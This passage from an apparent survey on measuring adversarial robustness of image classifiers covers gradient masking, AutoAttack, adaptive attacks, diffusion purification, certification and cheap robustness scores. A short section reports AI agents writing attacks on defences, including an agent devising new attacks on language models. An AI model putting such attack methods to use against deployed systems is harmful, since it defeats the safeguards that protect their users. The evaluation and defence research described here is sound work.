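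The cap also rests on estimates that are weak for photographs. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures is unknown, so Zhang and Sun approximated it by kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on each sample and adds up the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions the samples are so sparse that the bumps probably make the classes overlap more than they really do. Their Bayes error estimates for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, lie between 3.1% and 5.2%. By definition no classifier can have an error below the Bayes error, yet the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has an error of 0.5%.

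Zhang and Sun reply to the separation argument of Yang and colleagues with evidence from human labels. When several people relabelled the CIFAR-10 pictures, over a third of the pictures received uncertain labels. This is good evidence that people find small pictures hard to read, but weaker evidence that the official labels are unpredictable, because networks predict them so well.

The limit also depends on how error is defined. When Zhang and Sun required the label of every altered input to be correct for both its own position and the original one, their Moons network's score fell from 84.24% to practically zero, because almost every point has some neighbour from the other crescent. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows that the limit rises if the classifier may fail on a small share of each neighbourhood, which is called probabilistic robustness.

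Until someone has a trustworthy estimate of the limit for photographs, it is safer for a joint measure to report raw percentages than robust accuracy as a share of such a cap. On CIFAR-10, the network that Zhang and Sun trained has a certified accuracy of 60.12% at 2/255 and would score 89% of the cap, while the most robust network in Bunzel's collection would score 112% at four times the budget.

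## How far can robust accuracy measured by simulated attacks be trusted?

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy have different kinds of error. If a network correctly labels 60% of 10,000 test images, its accuracy on all images from the same source is probably within one percentage point of 60%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many test sets, and four times as many images would halve the margin.

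A measured robust accuracy of 60% has sampling error, and it is also only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more of the images. A larger test set reduces only the sampling error. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports new attacks on 49 defended networks. All but one had a lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

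Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it in reasonable time for large ones. (Certified accuracy errs the other way, since it counts only the inputs for which a proof succeeds.)

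Because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, a joint score that rises with it is also an upper bound, apart from sampling error. However, the difference between two classifiers' scores doesn't limit the true difference in either direction. If one network scores 60% and another 55%, the first may be ahead only because the attack on it was weaker.

This happened among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Four of them are listed below with their ranks.

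| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as published | Robust accuracy, Croce and Hein | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

The top two networks in the published ranking also had higher clean accuracy than the third, so they seemed to have avoided much of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Any reasonable score combining the two would have put them first. Ranking by accuracy under attack tends to favour such networks, because a network can reach the top either by being robust or by defeating the particular attack its developers ran.

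### Gradient masking

A network can withstand an attack without being robust. PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, and a defence causes gradient masking when it makes the gradient useless for finding alterations that would still fool the network. For example, a developer can mask gradients by multiplying the network's scores by a large constant. A network converts its score for each label into a probability by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying every score by 100 reduces the probability of "dog" to about $10^{-217}$, which a computer stores as zero in single precision. The loss is then exactly zero, and so is its gradient. PGD moves each pixel according to the gradient's sign, so it leaves the picture at its starting point.

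Multiplying the scores doesn't change the label of any picture, because the highest score is still the highest. The network is as easy to fool as before, but its measured robust accuracy has gone up. Croce and Hein found a published network with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean pictures and 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss, but their full set of attacks cut it to 40.22%. In a separate test, ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy once they divided the scores by a constant.

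Athalye and colleagues sorted the defences that cause masking by design into three kinds and found a way around each.

- Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth function for it when computing the gradient. For a step that returns nearly the same picture, the substitute can be no change at all.
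- Some defences change the picture or the network at random, so one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Others pass the picture through a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable, whose gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

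"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, all within the threat models that the original papers set. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking.

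Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, attacks with no budget limit that still fail on some inputs, random guessing that finds alterations gradient-based attacks missed, and larger budgets that don't raise the success rate. The second sign is suspicious because an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier can do everything an attacker without it can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be missing alterations that fool the classifier.

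The five signs can reveal gradient masking, but some defences that mask gradients show none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observe that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence doesn't mask gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

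### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, to address unreliable evaluations. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with a step of 2ε, twice the maximum allowed perturbation, and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best image found so far.

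The first part maximises the usual loss, which the multiplication trick defeats. The second replaces it with the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the scores are 5, 4 and 0 and the first label is correct, the ratio is −1/5. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the ratio is still −1/5. The ratio becomes positive when a wrong label has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

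The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted label and checks whether it is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that tries up to 5,000 changes to each image. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it directly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoAttack's combination of attacks matters because each can fail badly alone. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. The largest gap between the accuracy an attack left and the accuracy left by the strongest single attack on the same network was 89 points for the first attack, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for the second attack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

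### RobustBench

The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard test every entry with AutoAttack under fixed budgets, independently of the developers. They admit only networks that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation while labelling an image. In their experience, defences that break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder to run without becoming much more robust, and no standard test evaluates them reliably.

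AutoAttack can still overestimate the robust accuracy of a network that follows the rules. One entry keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Small changes to a picture alter which outputs survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, which reduced it to 7.40%. They added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points. At the time, only this network triggered it.

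The leaderboard has one column for AutoAttack and another for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. For the three most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the paper, the two columns differ by 0.01 to 0.06 points. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the best attack beats the second best by 0.03 points. So the known attacks agree closely on deterministic networks made robust by adversarial training. This is decent evidence that the upper bound they give is near the true robust accuracy, but the attacks mostly search in similar ways, so their agreement can't rule out a better one.

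RobustBench is still the usual reference in 2026. Habibi and colleagues write that researchers commonly test deterministic CIFAR classifiers with standard AutoAttack and report the results there. They cite RobustBench figures only as context for their own classifier, which is randomised and so needs a different version of AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench paper, from March 2021, had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 collection has 75.28%.

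### Attacks built for one defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 published defences, chosen to illustrate different strategies, and lowered the accuracy of each well below the reported figure. Nearly all 13 papers had included an adaptive attack. The share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, so skipping this step was no longer the main reason for overestimated robustness.

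One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that doesn't track whether the attack succeeds, so that even a perfect search can end on a picture the classifier still labels correctly. Several papers also combined a new defence with adversarial training and produced a classifier less robust than one trained with adversarial training alone, because the attack they used in training was too weak to find alterations that fool the classifier.

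The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known tools. But no single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This complicates a joint measure, because a fixed test treats all classifiers alike but may be much too easy on some of them. Adaptive attacks give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound depends on the skill and patience of whoever attacked each classifier, so two such results aren't strictly comparable. The two columns on RobustBench are a reasonable compromise.

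### Masking in a standard training method

Masking can occur without an unusual design. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found it in TRADES, the method Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper on the trade-off. TRADES adds a term to the training loss that grows when the network's output on an altered picture differs from its output on the original. A setting called β controls the term's weight.

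Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. Some runs came out normally and others did not. An example of each is shown below.

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, ten steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run has higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy under PGD, but about half the other run's robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Developers often use PGD to decide which version of a network to keep, because AutoAttack takes much longer, and here they would choose the wrong one.

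The training loss probably explains why PGD overestimates the network's robustness. PGD searches for an altered picture whose output is far from the original's, and training pushes the two outputs to match. The network can lower this loss by becoming robust, or by making the loss surface so jagged that PGD can't find altered pictures with different outputs. During some periods of training, the network labelled altered training pictures more accurately than unaltered ones, which makes sense only if the attack had stopped working.

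How often this happens depends on the settings. Li and colleagues ran each combination of β, batch size and learning rate ten times, and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With β at 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven runs in ten were unstable. With β at 1, every run was unstable at every batch size and learning rate tested, while with β at 6, at most one in ten was. Low values of β favour clean accuracy, so when a researcher varies β to trace the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, PGD is most likely to overstate the robustness of the networks with the highest clean accuracy. The problem was less common on CIFAR-10, which has fewer categories.

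AutoAttack catches these cases, mostly thanks to Square Attack. As a remedy, Li and colleagues monitor a quantity during training that shows whether PGD has converged on a peak, and add random noise to the inputs when that quantity passes a threshold.

### The fall of diffusion-based purification

Purification defences clean up an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The best-known, DiffPure, adds random noise intended to mask the attacker's alteration, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would have put it ahead of the adversarially trained networks of the time.

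Attackers have difficulty computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps because it takes so much memory, so early evaluations used approximations. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient, averaged over more random draws and ran more steps. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 45.83%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier researchers' code for computing full gradients. In some programs, rounding made the denoising model run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward calculations. Others averaged too few random draws. With corrected gradients and the same test as earlier work, the three researchers lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from a published 62.11% to 48.05%.

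They also objected that earlier evaluators purified the final altered picture only once before recording whether the label was right. Purification is random, so the same picture may pass one test and fail the next. If it fails on 10% of tries, a single try counts it as robust 90% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already made this objection in *DiffHammer* and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to an error.

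| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 by Kassis and colleagues | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One purification of the final picture | 48.05% |
| Any of 20 purifications of the final picture may fail | 30.86% |
| Any of ten purifications at each attack step may fail | 17.19% |
| Majority vote over ten purifications | 39.45% |

The rows don't all use the same network, and the tests cover only 256 images, so the last figure has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. The spread across the rows is far larger. It comes partly from better attacks and partly from different assumptions about what an attacker may do. A spammer can resend a message as often as necessary, so 17.19% is the relevant figure for spam filtering. For a system that locks people out after one failure, the first row is more relevant. Kassis and colleagues recommend majority voting, which changes the defence, over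 relying on a single purification.

MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software omits the gradient through that guidance unless the programmer requests it, so the attack in the original evaluation had no meaningful gradient to follow. With the gradient included, robust accuracy dropped to 2.73% when one misclassification among 128 purifications counted as a failure, and to 25.78% when the prediction was decided by majority vote.

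Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and it reduced the robust accuracy of DiffPure with majority voting to about 3%. The attack limits changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ budget, so this result applies to a different threat model and doesn't correct the ℓ∞ figures. *TARO* (2026) found that two standard purifiers scored 0.0% under this attack and that its own purifier held up much better, but earlier purifiers also did well in their developers' own tests.

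Corrections to published robust accuracies spread slowly. In 2026, Habibi and colleagues described their classifier as better than earlier randomised defences, comparing its robust accuracy of 76.63% with 71.29% for DiffPure. The DiffPure figure predates the corrections, so the margin of about five points means little.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks are scarce because they take expert time, but language-model agents, which write and run code on their own, might be able to produce them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether they can. An agent receives a paper describing a defence and the code that implements it, and must produce images that fool the defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that Google engineers had rewritten as simple exercises. Even after a few hours of work, the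 team couldn't run most of the research code it tried to include, which suggests that outsiders can rarely check a published defence.

In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents together broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The strongest single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although they did almost equally well on the exercises. Agents have improved so much since those models came out in 2024 and 2025 that these figures are best read as lower bounds for current agents. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported that an agent had devised new attacks on language models that succeeded up to 40% of the time, compared with 10% or less for existing methods.

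That weakens the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An evaluator could attack every classifier with the same agent and computing budget, which would make the attacks both tailored and comparable. The results would depend on the agent, so evaluators would need to rerun the attacks before comparing scores from different years.

### Fitting a public test

A fixed public test becomes less informative as people design for it. A developer who tries 50 variants of a defence and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack score will also be selecting for variants that AutoAttack happens to attack poorly. This can happen without any intent to deceive. In TRADES, training itself produced a model that exploited the weakness in PGD.

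RobustBench addresses the risk that classifiers become specialised to resist its standard attack, AutoAttack. It invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks on any entry, and its stated policy is to adopt a stronger standard attack if one consistently beats AutoAttack with a similar amount of computation. The paper also reports that some attacks may have become specialised to two well-known networks because researchers had tested new attacks on them so often.

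It is hard to tell how much defences have already been fitted to the attacks used to test them. The top models in the RobustBench paper were all variants of adversarial training, and extra attacks hardly changed their scores, which suggests very little fitting among them. The risk is greatest for unfamiliar designs, so their high scores are the least reliable, though also the most interesting. Anyone reporting a joint measure should therefore record which attack produced each robust accuracy, how much computation it used and when it was run, and replace the figure whenever someone finds a lower one.

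## Can robustness be measured without simulating attacks?

An evaluator can measure robustness without simulating attacks by proving that no alteration within the budget changes the label, measuring how often random alterations change it, or computing a score from the network's outputs or internal values. Only a proof gives a figure that no later attack within the budget can lower. Failed attacks don't show that a classifier is robust, because a better attack may exist.

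### Randomised smoothing

It is hard to prove how a large network behaves around an input, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a smoothed version of the network instead. Their method turns any network, which they call the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier labels a picture by making many copies of it, adding random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and returning the label that the base classifier gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Other researchers had proposed the method earlier, with looser guarantees.

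Suppose the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then keeps the same label for every input within an ℓ2 distance $R$ of the original:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. Since $p_B$ can't exceed $1-p_A$, the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If σ is 0.5 and $p_A$ is at least 0.9, no alteration smaller than about 0.64 can change the label.

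The proof relies on the overlap between the cloud of noisy copies of the original picture and that of the altered one. Altering the picture by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, so the two clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues showed that the base classifier that would lose the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for the top label falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. With σ = 0.5 and a starting share of 90%, an alteration of 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the votes, and one of 0.64 leaves at least 50%, beyond which the top label could lose its majority. The proof assumes nothing else about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

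Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so certifying a picture involves sampling:

1. Run 100 noisy copies through the base classifier and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the value is above one half, put it into the formula and return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

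Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the evaluator can conclude only that $p_A$ is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This is why there are zeros in the results below, which are for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
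| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of each picture, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness reappears as a single setting.

Every figure in the table, including clean accuracy, is for the smoothed classifier. The proof doesn't make the base classifier any harder to fool. Pairing the base classifier's clean accuracy with the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy would present results from two classifiers as if they came from one.

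The classifier that a developer deploys may also differ from the one that was certified, because certification took 15 seconds per picture from CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds per picture from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand categories. For everyday predictions on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used far fewer noisy copies of each picture. With 100 copies, the system took 0.15 seconds, labelled 65% of the pictures correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it labelled 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. An attacker can force an abstention by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

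The certificates are for ℓ2 distance. A radius of 0.5 covers every change to a CIFAR-10 image that alters each pixel value by at most about 2.3/255, so the 43% in the table also holds for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, and none of the four smoothed classifiers certified more than 14% of the images even at 1.5.

### Neural network verifiers

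A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that no alteration within the budget changes the label. Complete verifiers can settle every case given enough time. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that none had scaled past networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes fail to prove a true statement.

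Many incomplete verifiers go through the network layer by layer and compute a range that contains every value each unit could take. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units both copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero. A verifier that tracks only the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2 for the third unit, and if the label depends on the sign, it can't certify the input. Verifiers tighten such ranges by splitting the problem into smaller cases.

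A proof of robustness can also be wrong if the verifier that produces it has a bug. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested verifiers on cases where they knew the right answer. They trained 26 small networks to be wrong at 260 chosen points, each within the perturbation budget of some input, and to resist attack everywhere else. They then attacked each input with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and kept the 206 inputs for which neither attack succeeded. Each of these inputs has a known adversarial example, so a verifier that reports any of them as safe has a bug.

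Three well-known verifiers have wrongly certified cases with planted counterexamples. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified all nine cases in one of their two modes. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 29 of 30 cases on three other networks. Zhou and colleagues traced the α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failures to a shared code library that mishandled one type of layer, and the library's developers fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's failures remains unknown. Researchers had usually checked verifiers by comparing their answers, which would not have exposed the error that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared.

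The networks were tiny, with 10 to 75 input numbers, and Zhou and colleagues built them to be difficult, so neither these failure rates nor the attack results from the 206 cases carry over to ordinary networks. The 206 cases do prove that AutoAttack and a very long PGD search can both miss successful alterations. In two networks the team examined, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

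The annual competition for verifiers has since adopted the benchmark. In the version that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes, every case has a successful alteration, so a verifier that returns "verified" probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers.

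### Bracketing the true value

As Zhang and Sun point out, certified accuracy underestimates robustness and accuracy under attack overestimates it. If an evaluator measures both on the same classifier with the same budget, true robust accuracy on the test set lies between them.

Suppose one network has 45% certified accuracy and 58% accuracy under attack, and another has 40% and 62%. The evaluator can't rank them, because the first network's robust accuracy could be 18 points higher than the second's (58% against 40%) or 17 points lower (45% against 62%). The midpoints, 51.5% and 51%, don't help because they aren't estimates of robust accuracy. To rank the networks, the evaluator needs to study only the inputs that survived the attack but aren't certified, which make up 13% of the test set for the first network and 22% for the second. A third network with a range of 63% to 70% would rank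 above both without further study. If a joint score rises with robust accuracy, the evaluator can bound it by computing it at each end of the range.

Ranking networks by certified accuracy alone favours those that are easy to verify. According to Zhang and Sun, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The most robust network in Bunzel's collection is probably more robust than the 2023 record holder, but if no verifier can handle it, its robust accuracy at 8/255 is known only to lie between zero and 75.28%.

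### From the test set to new data

The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5 on 10,000 test pictures. Estimating its certified accuracy on new pictures requires two corrections. The first is for certificates that may be wrong, since each has up to a 0.1% chance of error. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for this, which lowers the figure for the test pictures to 42.8% with 99.9% confidence. The second is the usual margin for sampling error, which is about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 pictures at 99.9% confidence.

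With at least 99.8% confidence, the smoothed classifier will correctly label at least 41.3% of new pictures, even if an attacker changes each one by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5. This guarantee covers both generalisation and robustness, and no simulated attack can provide it. With a test set of 10,000 pictures, the range of 45% to 58% widens to about 43.5% to 59.5% for new data.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The test pictures must be independent random draws from the same source as the new ones, so the guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift. The attacker must stay within the budget, and no change within the budget may alter the correct label. The developer must not have used the test pictures to choose the network, the noise level or the radius.

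A developer who tried 20 classifiers and reported the best can still get a valid figure by dividing the error probability equally among all 20. This widens the margin from 1.5 to 1.9 points. Nobody can make this correction for CIFAR-10 as a whole, because researchers have used its public test set to choose among an unknown number of designs.

### Random neighbours

Since a guarantee against every alteration is expensive, some researchers settle for a guarantee against most of them. An input counts as probabilistically robust if the classifier labels it correctly and gives the same label to all but a small fraction κ of its neighbourhood:

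$$\Pr_{x' \sim V(x)}\big[f(x') \neq f(x)\big] \le \kappa$$

Here $V(x)$ is a distribution over the neighbourhood, such as the uniform distribution over all permitted alterations. In their paper on this measure, Zhang and Sun cite tolerances from 1% to 50% and prove that κ must be below one half. They put the loss of clean accuracy at about 5% when κ is 0.1, compared with 35% for training that aims at full certificates. Testing takes little computation. If 300 random neighbours produce no errors, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

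Measuring robustness to random changes is useful for studying camera noise, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Take a classifier that adds up the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose a picture has a total of 10. Random changes of up to 8/255 per number mostly cancel out and shift the total by about 1, so the chance that they change the label is less than one in a billion billion. An attacker who changes every number by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the total can lower it by 96, so changes about a tenth as large are enough to change the label. The classifier is therefore probabilistically robust on this picture at any practical tolerance, even though an attacker can easily change its answer.

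Randomised smoothing also starts from the share of noisy copies of an input that the network labels correctly. It uses that share to give a worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee covers only a classifier that takes a vote over the network's labels for the noisy copies. With probabilistic robustness, the developer normally deploys the original network, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### CLEVER

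CLEVER is a score that estimates how far an attacker would have to move an input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the lead that the top label $c$ has over each other label $j$ at an input $x_0$. If that lead can't shrink faster than some maximum rate as the input changes, no alteration smaller than the lead divided by the rate can overturn it:

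$$\beta = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

The rate $L_j$ is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the lead anywhere in a ball around the input. With a lead of 5 and a steepest slope of 10 per unit of distance, an attacker must move the input at least 0.5 to erase the lead. This bound is guaranteed if the evaluator knows the steepest slope, but computing that slope for a large network isn't feasible. CLEVER instead measures the slope at random points in the ball and estimates the largest one using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

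Weng and colleagues tested the score on large ImageNet networks and found that it agreed with the size of the alterations that strong attacks needed. The score also rose for two defences. One was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. That result is doubtful support for the score, because Carlini and Wagner had shown that defensive distillation fails against stronger attacks (recounted in Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*).

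Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and the estimate can be too high. His example rounds each pixel value to the nearest of 256 levels before passing the image to an undefended network. The output is then flat almost everywhere, with jumps between levels. CLEVER's random points all fall where the output is flat, so it measures a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust, although the network is as easy to fool as before. Gradient masking can therefore mislead CLEVER, just as it can mislead gradient attacks.

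CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps, which the theory covers but random sampling still misses. He added that rounding makes every function on a digital computer jump, and that CLEVER's users get no warning when this distorts the result.

Later that year, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed handling steps like rounding with the smooth substitute that Athalye and colleagues use to attack them. This works if the evaluator knows which part of the network to replace. But adaptive attacks require the same expertise, and much of CLEVER's appeal was that it avoided the need for it.

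### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use neither attacks nor gradients. They have a generative model produce pictures of known classes, run each through the classifier once, and record

$$g = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{f_c - \max_{k \neq c} f_k,\; 0\Big\}$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. The score is the average of $g$. A picture with 80% for the correct class and 10% for the runner-up contributes 0.88, and a wrong answer contributes zero, so clean accuracy enters the score as well. Li, Chen and Ho present the average as a certified lower bound on the mean ℓ2 alteration needed to change the label of a generated picture. They also prove how many pictures suffice. For the average to be within 0.05 of its long-run value with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 128,000.

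The score's ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks from RobustBench agreed closely with AutoAttack's, and on CIFAR-10 the score took up to 2,000 times less computation. AutoAttack's ranking of ImageNet networks also depended on which images were used. Rankings from random samples of 10,000 images had an average correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from all 50,000.

The score doesn't certify robustness, because the multiplication trick from the previous section pushes nearly every probability to 0 or 1 without changing how far an attacker has to move any picture. A network that labels 95% of the pictures correctly would then score about 1.19, even if an alteration of 0.1 were enough to fool it on all of them. Such a bound makes sense for probabilities averaged over noise, as in randomised smoothing, but the formula uses raw probabilities.

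The agreement with AutoAttack is evidence about those 22 defended networks, but it doesn't show that the score would detect an overconfident network with no defence. Li, Chen and Ho also describe a calibrated version, which adjusts the scale of the outputs to match the alterations found by an attack. That may fix the scale, but it means the score is no longer independent of attacks.

### The Robustness Difference Index

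Another cheap score comes from Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, who call it the Robustness Difference Index (Talluri calls it the Robustness Diagnostic Index). It uses the values in the network's second-to-last layer, its features. Inputs that get the same label form a cluster in this space. IntraD is the average distance from an input's features to the centre of its cluster, and InterD is the average distance from the cluster centres to their common centre:

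$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD} - \mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD}, \mathrm{IntraD})}$$

If these distances are 10 and 5, the index is 0.5. It is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and well separated. The labels are the network's own predictions, so clean accuracy doesn't directly affect the index.

Song and colleagues trained six or seven network designs on each of five image collections and attacked them with four methods. They also tested five speech recognisers. On all six data sets, ranking the networks by the index gave the same order as ranking them by average accuracy under attack. The index took 4.4 seconds per network on average, compared with 133 seconds for PGD.

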